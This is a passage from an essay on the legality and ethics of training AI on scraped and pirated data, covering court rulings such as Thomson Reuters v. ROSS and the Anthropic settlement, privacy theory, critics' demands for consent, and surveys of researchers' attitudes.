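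The two judges also handled piracy differently. Alsup considered the pirated library on its own, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloading by its purpose, which was training. Chhabria left open a separate claim about Meta's use of peer-to-peer networks, where people often share a file while downloading it.

### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

The first American appeals court to rule on training and fair use ruled against the company that had done the copying. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up founded by three computer science students from Toronto, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions, which are in the public domain. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a legal question and several passages marked as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database,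 whose editors write short "headnotes" summarising points of law.

In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas refused to decide fair use without a trial. He changed course in February 2025, ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (Bibas, 2025) that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and had no fair use defence. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, agreed. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. It ran advertisements comparing itself to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

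The court stressed that ROSS's program was not generative AI, meaning it didn't write anything new. Thomson Reuters had asked for such a narrow ruling. Its brief, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, conceded that copying by AI companies might sometimes be fair. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI or Meta may train on novels. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect people to test its reasoning in cases on that question almost immediately.

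But the decision seriously undermines the simple argument that a company that republishes nothing owes nothing. ROSS's users saw only public-domain text, and the program had used the headnotes to learn which passages answer which questions. If republication were all that mattered, ROSS would have had a better case than a company whose model writes whole chapters. It lost because its product competed with Thomson Reuters's. The same court had found in April 2026 that UpCodes was probably entitled to republish copyrighted building standards word for word, since they had become part of the law (Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit probes fair use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* discusses the contrast). So purpose and competition seem to count for more than whether anyone sees the copied text.

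Reactions did not divide neatly between writers and technology companies. Madigan wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. But Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court for doing "a disservice to fair use". It also said the judges had misapplied the rule that nobody can own an expression when there are few other ways to state the idea, an obvious concern with one-sentence summaries of the law.

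### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a December 2025 trial over its pirated library. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* reports that the company had complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle, with possible damages of more than $1 trillion. That figure seems to come from multiplying the statutory maximum of $150,000 by all seven million pirated copies. The maximum for the works the settlement eventually covered would have been about $72 billion.

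Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the class action. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, four times the usual statutory minimum. By April, people had filed claims for 91.3 percent of the works. Where a publishing contract is still in force, the author normally splits the money equally with the publisher, which many authors resent, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Three law firms and a class member filed appeals in August, mostly about fees and who was left out.

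A work qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within set time limits. Most of the seven million files were left out because they were duplicates, foreign books or books that nobody had registered in time.

Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and a similar site, the Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies made from them. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, the company has represented that neither collection was in the training data of any model it sold. If so, Anthropic paid for having taken and copied the books, and press reports that it paid authors for training Claude on their pirated books are slightly wrong.

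The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for the future. Authors gave up claims about past downloading and copying, but kept any claims about what Claude writes and about anything the company did on or after 25 August 2025. Because the case settled, no higher court will review Alsup's ruling on training. After the settlement was approved, an Anthropic lawyer told Reuters that the fair use ruling "remains the law today" (*US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). But it is one trial judge's ruling, and other judges are free to reject it, as Chhabria partly did. In November 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still described the question as unsettled.

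### Lawful but not agreed to

Even if judges end up treating most training as fair use, an author can still say that nobody asked her. Fair use covers copying without permission, so a fair use ruling can't show that she gave permission.

Defenders of training reply that authors were never entitled to be asked. Reviewers can quote a novel and comedians can parody a song without the author's consent. If authors could veto every use of their work, they would veto the ones they disliked, and the public would lose a lot of criticism and scholarship. Copyright gives authors a limited set of rights so that they have a reason to write, and those rights have never included control over learning from a book.

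I think this reply would be fairly persuasive if the only complaint were about copyright, but the complaint is often worded more broadly. The people in LAION's photographs mostly don't own the copyright in them, and they object to being in a dataset at all. Fair use doesn't address that objection. The comparison with human readers is also weaker than it looks, because readers usually buy the book or borrow a copy that a library has bought.

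Lemley and Casey also argue that nobody could ask so many owners, which is right about a web crawl but looks doubtful for published books. The administrator of the Anthropic settlement collected contact details from writers' organisations, more than 170 publishers and commercial databases, and its notices apparently reached the owners of 99.5 percent of the listed works. Administering the settlement, including handling claims, was expected to cost about $15 million, or roughly $31 per work. Registered books are easier to trace than most, and people answer more readily when they expect to be paid, but it was possible to find the owners of these books.

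### How an unsettled question keeps a practice going

Uncertainty about the law can help a collection norm to survive, even if nobody intends it. A team deciding whether to copy without asking can compare two costs. Copying is cheaper if

$$p \cdot q \cdot D < L$$

where $p$ is the chance that an owner sues, $q$ is the chance of losing, $D$ is the damages and $L$ is the cost of getting permission. The linguists on Corpora-List in 2003 reasoned more or less this way, and for them $p$ was tiny. While no judge has ruled, $q$ is anybody's guess, so people who want the data can choose a comfortable guess and colleagues can't show that they are wrong.

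A guess about whether copying is legal can go unresolved for years. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and the appeal ruling came six years later, when ROSS was already bankrupt. Over those years, researchers who asked permission would have fallen behind those who didn't. Asking could even have created a legal risk, because if companies pay for training data, copyright owners can point to a market that unlicensed copying harms. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost licence fees, but Judge Bibas did count harm to a potential market for AI training data. A cautious lawyer might therefore well have advised against buying the first licence.

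Legal uncertainty can also make people more cautious. In 2007 the legal scholar James Gibson described how film-makers and publishers pay for licences they may not need, because the insurers and distributors they depend on won't take the risk. Judges then see that people usually pay, and conclude that the law requires payment. Machine learning researchers faced equally unclear law but got used to copying without a licence. The most likely reason is that for most of this period nobody they depended on, such as a conference, a funder or a cloud provider, asked to see one.

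## The case for asking first and who made it

A third view is that researchers should have asked the people concerned, whether or not the law required it. Its supporters make two different complaints. People whose faces or private lives are in a dataset mostly object to strangers studying them in ways they never expected. Writers and artists mostly object to others using their work without asking, crediting or paying them. Payment might settle a novelist's complaint, but it would do little for a woman who doesn't want police suppliers testing software on her face.

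### What goes with a holiday photograph

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that people share information with expectations that depend on the setting, and that moving it to another setting can wrong them even if it was never secret. She called this idea contextual integrity. Her law review article discussed shopper cards and closed-circuit cameras, and it appeared three years before Labeled Faces in the Wild, but it answers a common defense of collecting data from the web, which is that the material was already public.

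In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it is shared, which she calls the transmission principle. Consent is one such principle, and others include confidentiality, sale and legal compulsion.

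Suppose a father posts a picture of his daughter on a beach to Flickr in 2006 under a Creative Commons licence, and a research team later puts it in a face dataset.

| | On Flickr | In the face dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | The daughter | The daughter |
| Sender | Her father | Researchers she has never heard of |
| Recipient | Relatives, friends and anyone browsing the site | Laboratories, companies and government agencies |
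| Type of information | What the family did on holiday | What her face looks like to a recognition program |
| Transmission principle | People may look, and may reuse the picture if they credit her father | Anyone may download it with a million others, without telling the family |

Only the subject has stayed the same. Someone who says the picture was public all along is considering who could see it in 2006 and ignoring the other changes. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about street cameras, noting that passers-by can see one another but not whoever is watching the video.

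A changed flow may still be acceptable. Nissenbaum starts by favouring established expectations, then asks whose interests the new flow serves, which moral and political values it affects, and whether it helps or hinders the purposes of the original setting. The daughter gains almost nothing from being in the dataset, and parents who hear about such datasets may stop sharing pictures. But the risk to her from one picture among a million may be very small. A dataset for teaching cameras to find faces would probably pass this test more easily than one for identifying strangers.

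Flickr's users may not have had settled expectations in 2006, when the site was two years old. And if researchers scrape photographs for long enough, people may come to expect it, and the presumption would then favour the scrapers. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may find her trust in established norms naive, since the powerful often shape them. She relies on the later questions to identify such cases.

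Contextual integrity also doesn't require asking first in every case. Under it, a doctor can be right to report an infectious disease against the patient's wishes, and a use of data can be wrong even if people agreed to it by clicking a button. So it gives the critics a good reason to deny that public material is free for any use, but it doesn't imply that every dataset needs signed consent forms.

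### A Harvard class on Facebook

Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, examined a study that collected students' Facebook data without asking them. In March 2006, sociologists from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, began downloading the profiles of an entire first-year class of 1,640 students. They planned to repeat this every year until the students graduated, and they also got the students' housing records. Facebook, the college and its ethics board had all given permission.

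The team released the first year's data on 25 September 2008 without naming the students or the college. Anyone could download the codebook, which described the data. Zimmer used the class size and the team's public remarks to narrow more than 2,000 possible colleges to seven. Only Harvard offered the exact set of subjects listed in the codebook. He never opened the dataset or tried to identify a student. But the codebook showed that Delaware, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana and Wyoming had one student each, so someone who knew the student from Montana could probably have looked up their political views. By 8 October the team had suspended approval of new requests for the data.

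Jason Kaufman, who led the project, replied that almost everything in the dataset was on Facebook. He compared the team to a researcher taking notes in a public square, who doesn't need consent from everyone who walks past. Zimmer answered that nobody in a square can record the home state, politics and friendships of a whole class for four years. The team had also used Harvard research assistants, who could see profiles that some students had probably opened only to people at the university. If so, some of the data had never been public in the ordinary sense.

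Kaufman also asked what hackers would want with the information. Zimmer thought Kaufman was assuming that a breach of privacy has to cause some further harm, such as fraud or embarrassment. He preferred the view that taking people's profiles out of their intended setting and collecting them for outsiders to study is an affront to their dignity, even if nothing else happens to them. This view is harder to prove than the point about the research assistants. Argument is unlikely to persuade a reader who doesn't feel the affront, and an ethics board can't use Zimmer's distinction to decide how to weigh dignity against a valuable study.

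The sociologists had at least consulted a board, removed names and made users sign an agreement. Microsoft's celebrity dataset, released eight years later, included people's names.

### Researchers who did not think they were studying people

Few computer scientists saw a problem. Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, suggest this is because they, like mathematicians and statisticians, had historically thought of themselves as working on systems. They used data about people to test the systems, and weren't interested in the people themselves. The American exemption of public data from ethics review made this easier, and was based on the assumption that such research carries little risk.

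Metcalf and Crawford consider that assumption mistaken, because the risk depends on what someone combines the data with. Their example is a 2016 study that tried to confirm the identity of the street artist Banksy with a technique for tracking serial criminals. The researchers started with a man whom a newspaper had named as Banksy, looked up his and his wife's former addresses in the electoral rolls, and compared these and other places from his life with a map of the artworks. They wrote that they respected the man's privacy and had therefore used only public data. Someone could use a face dataset to help single a person out like this, though the dataset doesn't do so itself.

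Unlike most readers of philosophy and social science journals, the US Department of Health and Human Services had some power over what computer scientists collected, because it was revising the Common Rule, the regulations that American ethics boards apply. The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society's *Letter on Proposed Changes to the Common Rule* told the department about the council members' concerns over how the 2015 proposals would affect data science. The revised rule of 2017 still exempted research on publicly available identifiable information.

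### Objections reach the dataset makers

By 2019 the objections were appearing where companies and computer vision researchers were more likely to see them. The artist Adam Harvey traced the origins and users of face datasets, a project that became Exposing AI. NBC News reported that IBM had built Diversity in Faces from people's Flickr photos. Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published an essay on ImageNet's categories of people, which included "Bad Person", "Call Girl" and "Failure".

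Journalists could also find the people in the pictures. Undark's *Limits to Growth* (2021) describes how a woman in North Carolina, whom it calls Marie, reacted when its reporter told her that Google's Open Images dataset included a close-up of a baby that she had posted to Flickr in the 2000s. "Oh, that's gross," she said. A Google spokesperson pointed to a statement by Creative Commons that training on licensed material requires no special permission from the licensor. That may be right about copyright, but Marie objected that a picture she had shared in one place had turned up in another, which is close to the problem Nissenbaum's theory describes.

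Prabhu and Birhane addressed computer vision researchers directly in the summer of 2020. They started from the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which made informed consent a basic rule of medical research after the Nazi experiments. They listed six large families of image datasets, including Google's private set of 300 million pictures, and gave the number of consensual images in each as zero. They hadn't surveyed the people in the pictures. They put zero because nobody had asked for consent, and some people who posted portraits of themselves under an open licence might have said yes.

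Prabhu and Birhane also had more direct evidence from the version of ImageNet used in the annual competition. Its categories are mostly animals and objects, but a face-analysis program found at least 101,070 people in 83,436 of its images. Some of the photographs in the swimwear and underwear categories were voyeuristic. Prabhu and Birhane ran pictures from such categories through commercial face-search sites and could easily identify the women, several of whom were teachers, doctors or professors. They withheld the details to avoid leading others to the pictures. They wrote that "in the wild", the field's usual term for unposed pictures, is often "a euphemism for without consent", and they wanted ethics review to be mandatory for large image datasets.

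The makers of Tiny Images soon withdrew it in response to the slurs and offensive images that Prabhu and Birhane had found. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes the makers' explanation that the dataset was too large, and its pictures too small, for people to check easily by eye. The makers did not give the lack of consent as a reason.

### What writers and artists asked for

The Guardian covered the complaint about using people's work without asking in September 2016, when it told some of the novelists whose books were in BookCorpus that Google was using the books to make its software more conversational. Google replied that this was fair use.

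Visual artists began to object in large numbers in 2022, after image generators such as Stable Diffusion let anyone request a picture in the style of a living artist. That December, artists covered the portfolio site ArtStation with protest images, and the site introduced a tag that let members ask AI companies not to use their work. The artists worried about competition as well as permission, because a client might now buy a generated picture instead of theirs.

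Thousands of authors signed an open letter from the Authors Guild in July 2023, asking AI companies for consent, credit and pay. The Atlantic's report on Books3 followed in August. *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a novelist who found their work in Books3 and emailed their agent. The agent had received dozens of similar messages that week and said there was no way to opt out. At the end of 2023 the Guild surveyed 2,400 members, and nearly all opposed training on their work without permission. The Guild was campaigning on the issue, and members who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer. The survey also doesn't show how members would have responded if someone had asked for permission.

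Gero and colleagues put that question to 33 North American writers, including professional novelists, poets and people who write fan fiction. Many were less hostile than the survey might suggest. They had learned to write by imitating other people and expected others to borrow from them in turn, so some felt ambivalent or positive about training. A novelist who had never used a language model called it "incredible" to have influenced how a machine thinks. A few writers from racial groups that are poorly represented in books and in models' output wanted to contribute.

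Their conditions varied:

- **Purpose.** A poet would have been much more interested in opting in if the collectors had explained why they wanted the poems.
- **Timing.** The same poet would have held some work back until it had stopped being useful to its author.
- **Pay.** People who lived on their writing mostly wanted money, though many writers would have asked less of a non-profit than of a rich company. A romance novelist compared training to foreign rights, which a publisher has to negotiate separately.
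- **Credit.** Some wanted to see their names listed, but a novelist doubted that any user would look through the names of 864,000 contributors.
- **Control.** Another condition was that nobody use the model to compete with the writer. The novelist who suggested it thought that users would simply lie about what they were doing.

The writers also had trouble working out a fair payment. One said they didn't want a cheque for 23 cents. The amount depends heavily on who shares the money. A novel of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, or one part in 3.7 million of the text OpenAI collected for GPT-3. If OpenAI had divided a billion dollars among all the owners in proportion to length, the novelist would have received about $270. If it had divided the same billion among only the owners of the two book collections, she would have received about $2,000, which is fairly close to the $3,000 per work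 in the Anthropic settlement.

The team did only thirty-three interviews and found some of the writers through its own contacts, so the results can't show how common each opinion is. But the interviews show that a writer can resent not being asked and still be willing to agree. Authors also disagreed in public. Authors Alliance told the US Copyright Office that most training was fair use, and that licensing schemes for it would be impractical and bad policy.

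### Datasheets as a compromise

Some of the critics proposed a reform that dataset makers could adopt without giving anything up. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) observed that even the simplest electronic component comes with a sheet describing its properties and recommended uses, while most datasets came with nothing comparable. They wrote a list of questions for dataset makers to read before collecting anything and to answer as they went. Several concern whether anyone notified the people in the data, whether those people consented and in what words, and whether they could withdraw consent later.

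The questions changed during about a year of trials. Product teams at two large technology companies tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical matters, so Gebru and colleagues spread those questions among the others. On lawyers' advice, they stopped asking outright whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead. Several research groups and companies tried the idea early on.

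The proposal is a compromise because a team can write that it notified nobody and asked nobody, and still release the dataset. The makers of the Pile later recorded the lack of consent for Books3 and included the books anyway. Gebru and colleagues hoped that having to write this down would make people reconsider, but they acknowledged that makers of scraped datasets may have no way to request consent. They also warned that a datasheet could expose a company to legal risk, which gives the company a reason to answer vaguely.

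Some of the people who had proposed documentation also thought it was too weak. Gebru co-wrote *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020), which says the recent interest in documentation and representative data addresses only part of the problem. Crawford, who proposed datasheets with Gebru, later complained to Undark that when critics find a deep conceptual fault in a dataset, its makers just delete a few labels.

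Jo and Gebru recommended that machine learning researchers learn from archivists, who also gather records of other people's lives. An archivist normally begins with a written statement of what the archive is for, and then looks for material that fits. Staff at the Hoover archives apply a collecting policy, appraise each proposed collection, and then review it item by item, at which point they may discard documents for privacy reasons. An archivist who breaks the profession's code of ethics can lose membership of a professional body. Some communities run their own archives, with systems such as Mukurtu, which lets indigenous groups decide who may see each photograph and what to call it. Researchers who scrape a million pictures usually start from whatever is available and have no comparable professional body to answer to.

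Jo and Gebru accept that copying these arrangements would add cost and delay. The comparison with archives also supports accountability better than it supports consent. An archive that buys a politician's papers gets letters from hundreds of people who never agreed to be in it, but somebody has to decide whether strangers may read those letters and can get into trouble for deciding badly.

### Replies to the critics

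The most common objection to asking first is that nobody can ask a billion people. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, had already argued that asking is a poor safeguard on the web, because people can't understand everything relevant to their choice when they accept a site's terms. She concluded that each setting needs substantive rules about what a website may collect, with whom it may share the information and on what conditions. Dataset makers could also leave out photographs of children or blur faces without contacting anybody. The difficulty of asking is a fair reason not to require a signature from every blogger, but it doesn't make every use acceptable.

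A second answer is to ask fewer people. In 2021 Facebook released Casual Conversations, a dataset of video and images of 3,100 people. It had paid them, and they can withdraw at any time. A Facebook manager told Undark that recording each person from many angles and in many kinds of lighting reduced the number of people needed, but that collecting the data this way took more money and time than scraping. Facebook designed the dataset mainly to check whether systems work equally well for different groups, so it doesn't show that a company could train a large model this way.

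Facebook could afford to pay 3,100 people and most university laboratories could not, which lends some support to the next reply, that consent would favour large companies. Prabhu and Birhane raised this doubt about their own suggestion of paying for pictures, and also worried that the volunteers would mostly be poor. Jo and Gebru proposed that small institutions share the cost through consortia, as libraries do when they buy journals. They conceded that library consortia have sometimes been slow and bureaucratic, with richer members holding more power, and that companies may refuse to share their best data. The Linguistic Data Consortium had been doing something like this for text and speech since 1992, so the idea is practical at that scale. Small groups may also have an advantage, because some of the writers Gero and colleagues interviewed would give a non-profit what they would refuse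 a company or charge it for, though nobody has shown that such goodwill could supply anything as large as the Pile.

The third reply is that a dataset of volunteers may represent the public badly. People who agree to take part can differ from those who refuse, and a system may work worse for groups that refuse more often. Metcalf and Crawford recount that sociologists made a stronger version of this point in 1979. The sociologists argued that if researchers studying racial discrimination in housing need every landlord's consent, the landlords who discriminate can refuse to take part.

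Critics answer that scraping doesn't produce a fair sample either. Jo and Gebru point out that OpenAI chose the pages in WebText through links on Reddit, and a 2013 survey found that Reddit's American users were disproportionately young, male and urban. They recommend inviting underrepresented groups to contribute, which a crawler can't do. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) also cites the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann's warning that including more people from a marginalised group can preserve the power relations that left them out. In face recognition, for example, a 2020 study described by Undark found that one open-source system was slightly better at recognising people whose pictures were in its training data. Underrepresented people may therefore suffer more mistakes, but people added to the data become a little easier to track. People deciding whether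 to take part would want to know about both risks, and a researcher who never contacts them can't learn which one matters more to them.

Paullada and colleagues quote a data scientist who described the usual practice as "if it is available to us, we ingest it". People who work that way haven't weighed the effort of asking against the loss of coverage. The reply about representativeness is a much better defence of researchers who first tried to recruit people and found that some groups were missing.

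### Objections by date

Objections often did not reach the people best placed to act on them. A dataset's makers could withdraw it, but only a government, a funder or a conference could set a rule for everybody. Among the objections below, only the council's letter went directly to such a body. Working inside a company did not guarantee influence. Gebru lost her job at Google in late 2020 after a dispute over a paper that criticised ever-larger language datasets. She said Google had fired her, and the company said it had accepted her resignation.

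| Date | Objector | Venue | Claim | Immediate response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | Nissenbaum | Law review | Moving public information to a new setting can violate privacy | None known from dataset makers |
| 2008–2010 | Zimmer | Blog, then ethics journal | Researchers exposed students who had not agreed to take part | The team suspended new access within two weeks of release |
| After September 2015 | Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society | Letter to the US health department | The proposed ethics rules raise concerns for data science | The 2017 rule kept an exemption for public data |
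| 2016 | Metcalf and Crawford | Social science journal | Research on public data can still harm people | None known from dataset makers |
| September 2016 | Novelists in BookCorpus | The Guardian | Nobody had told them about the use of their books | Google called it fair use |
| March 2018 | Gebru and colleagues | Online draft | Dataset makers should document notice and consent | Some research groups and companies tried datasheets |
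| 2019 | Adam Harvey; NBC News | Art project; news report | Researchers used people's faces without their knowledge | Several datasets went offline |
| 2019 | Crawford and Paglen | Essay and exhibition | ImageNet attached insults to pictures of real people | ImageNet's team judged 1,593 of 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive |
| January 2020 | Jo and Gebru | Machine learning fairness conference | Collectors need professional standards as well as documentation | None known |
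| Summer 2020 | Prabhu and Birhane | Preprint, then computer vision conference | Large image datasets lack consent and include abusive material | The makers of Tiny Images withdrew it |
| 2021 | Marie, a Flickr user | Undark | A company had used a baby photograph she shared online | Google cited Creative Commons |
| December 2022 | Visual artists | Protest on ArtStation | Companies should not train on art without permission | ArtStation added an opt-out tag |
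| July–December 2023 | Authors | Open letter, press and survey | Companies owe writers consent, credit and pay | The Eye removed Books3 after a complaint |

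## Did the people who collected the data think it was right?

Most of the people who objected to these datasets had not built them, so their objections aren't evidence of what the builders thought. Researchers may have sincerely believed that anything public was free to use. Or many may have had doubts but gone ahead because nobody around them objected or because a rival would otherwise get ahead. Surveys suggest that researchers were already divided by 2015. They hardly mention the subject in their papers, but internal messages at Meta show that some of the people who downloaded pirated books were uneasy about it.

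### What researchers say when somebody asks

University College London ran the largest survey, in the summer of 2024. The survey team gathered the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020, emailed a random 99,516 of them, and analysed 4,260 replies (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) gave the first results, including that researchers wanted "greater care for training data".

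Only one in four respondents thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images. More than 65 percent wanted some limit, either explicit permission or an opt-out. Among academics, 47 percent chose explicit permission from the original creator, as did 43 percent of people in industry, with no significant difference between the two groups.

AI researchers seem to think much as other people do on this question. Leaving out "don't know" answers, about half of the academics wanted explicit permission, as did about half of the British public in an earlier poll. With those answers included, the public's figure was only 37 percent, because a quarter of the public had answered "don't know", compared with 5 percent of the researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 20 percent of the public and 25 percent of industry researchers would allow training on anything publicly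 available. Without the "don't knows", both figures are a little over a quarter.

The response rate was 7.6 percent, counting everyone who started the survey. The analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply, and a large sample doesn't correct for that. But the bias would have to be big to overturn the main result. If people who would allow everything had been half as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 40 percent of the field instead of 25. If they had been a third as likely, they would make up half.

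The survey has two other limits that matter more here. It took place after authors had sued several companies and The Atlantic had written about Books3, so it can't show what researchers thought in 2015 or 2020. Respondents were also asked about AI companies, and a professor who scrapes Flickr for a face dataset could want OpenAI to ask permission without thinking she needs to.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked people to write down their biggest worry about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered, 1.1 percent mentioned how companies obtain or label training data. Yet when respondents picked harms from a list, the use of data without consent was among their top three. Apparently many researchers agree that this is a problem once somebody mentions it, but few bring it up themselves.

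In 2020 the journal Nature surveyed 480 researchers in face recognition, computer vision and AI. According to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*, 193 of them, or 40 percent, said researchers should get specific informed consent from the people whose faces they use. Others thought it was enough to comply with the picture's licence, as the makers of MegaFace and Diversity in Faces had done. Slightly under half said face recognition research should need approval from an ethics board. More than half wanted more ethics training, and only about a quarter of those had ever had any. ID Tech Wire saw little consensus in the answers. Several face datasets had already gone offline after bad publicity, so some respondents may have changed their minds shortly before the survey.

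In the earliest of the three surveys, from the spring of 2015, Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab's *Beyond the Belmont Principles* questioned 263 researchers who studied people through online data. Of these, 38 percent had degrees in computer science or engineering. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average answer was 3.98 on whether researchers may scrape online forums and 2.19 on whether researchers should ignore a website's terms of service when necessary to collect data, though they disagreed widely about the second. Many sites forbid scraping in their terms, so some respondents must have approved of scraping in general but disapproved of ignoring terms of service, which scraping often involves.

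Only 22 percent of respondents thought informed consent was always necessary for collecting online data, but 52 percent thought so for "personal information" and 65 percent for potentially sensitive information. Thirty-six percent said they had never used online data without consent, while 35 percent said they did so often or very often. Respondents agreed most about removal, with 91.5 percent saying that researchers should remove people from a dataset on request. The makers of BookCorpus and MegaFace never gave people the notice they would have needed to make such a request.

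Vitak and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in research ethics may have been more likely to take part. The respondents also weren't typical builders of training datasets. Still, the survey is the best evidence that, before the big controversies, researchers sincerely approved of scraping public posts, though it is poor evidence that they approved of collecting any data they could get.

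### What researchers choose to mention in papers

Researchers choose what to tell their colleagues in a paper. For *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna read 114 papers about 113 computer vision datasets made between 1994 and 2020. A hundred of the datasets contained people. The makers of five mentioned review by an ethics board or its equivalent, and the makers of five mentioned privacy. Conference papers are short, so some teams may have had approval and not said so. But in 85 percent of the papers, the researchers found room to present a new algorithm along with the data.

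Some dataset makers knew that people minded having their data collected. One team wanted photographs of faces before and after plastic surgery, wrote that privacy concerns made them extremely hard to get, and then took them from the web. Another team, which was collecting fingerprints from volunteers, reported as a difficulty that some of them changed their minds because of privacy. Both teams described people's reluctance as an obstacle to getting data, but only the fingerprint volunteers could withhold theirs.

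The PASCAL VOC paper, which describes a widely used benchmark for recognising objects, gives a scientific reason for using other people's pictures. It says personal photographs made a very "unbiased" dataset because no vision researcher had taken or selected them. People who knew about the research might have taken different pictures, so by this reasoning the photographers' ignorance was an advantage. A researcher could sincerely believe that without ever having formed an opinion about consent.

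Exceptions included a dataset of children's facial expressions, whose makers got consent from the parents and went through ethics review. Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that most of the field valued efficiency over what they call care, which is slower collection with more thought for the people involved. They acknowledge that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently.

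Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied machine learning more generally. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and marked each sentence in the main sections that presented something as desirable. Here is how many of the papers appealed to some of these values:

| Value or topic | Share of papers |
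| --- | --- |
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to new cases | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Any mention of possible negative effects | 2% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

The high figure for building on past work may help explain why so many teams were comfortable citing BookCorpus. Their colleagues admired work that built on earlier research, and citing the dataset looked diligent.

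The zeros are less damning than they look, because many highly cited papers present general methods, and research on a faster way to train a network may not involve pictures of people at all. Birhane and colleagues chose conference papers partly because researchers write them to win reviewers' approval, so their study is good evidence of what the field rewarded but much weaker evidence of what people thought privately. Birhane had also co-written the critique of ImageNet and may have begun the study with a view of the field, but the team published all its annotations for others to check.

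The surveys suggest that the field was less comfortable with collecting data without consent than its papers imply. In 2015, about half of Vitak's respondents wanted consent for collecting personal information, which would presumably include a recognisable face. Hardly any of the papers on datasets of people discuss whether to ask for consent. Mostly different researchers answered the surveys and wrote the papers, so the mismatch doesn't prove that anybody hid a doubt.

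### What Meta's staff wrote to each other

Lawsuits have forced companies to hand over messages that employees never expected to become public. These messages are better evidence of private doubts than a survey, although the authors' lawyers chose which ones to quote. Statements in the court files also differ in strength. A finding is something a judge has stated as fact in a ruling, an admission is a company's statement about its own conduct, and an allegation is an opponent's claim that no judge has ruled on.

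Judge Chhabria found that Meta first tried to pay for books. Publishers Weekly reports from his ruling that Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. The licensing talks stalled in spring 2023, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved using unlicensed material instead. According to PPC Land, one difficulty was that individual authors, rather than publishers, usually held the rights to license books for AI training, so Meta would have had to deal with far more people.

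Meta has admitted downloading LibGen by torrent, according to Worlab's *Torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn’t feel right* (2025), which reposts a press report. Authors allege that Meta took at least 81.7 terabytes from several shadow libraries through a site called Anna's Archive.

In the *Kadrey letter re crime fraud exception* (2025), the authors' lawyers also quote a Meta memo that calls LibGen "a dataset we know to be pirated" and records that it was approved for Llama 3 after somebody escalated the matter. Kate Knibbs in Wired describes an employee's warning that press coverage of the use of LibGen could weaken Meta's negotiating position with regulators. Chhabria quoted the warning in an order, so there is little doubt that somebody wrote it. One engineer told a colleague that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn’t feel right" and added a smiling face.

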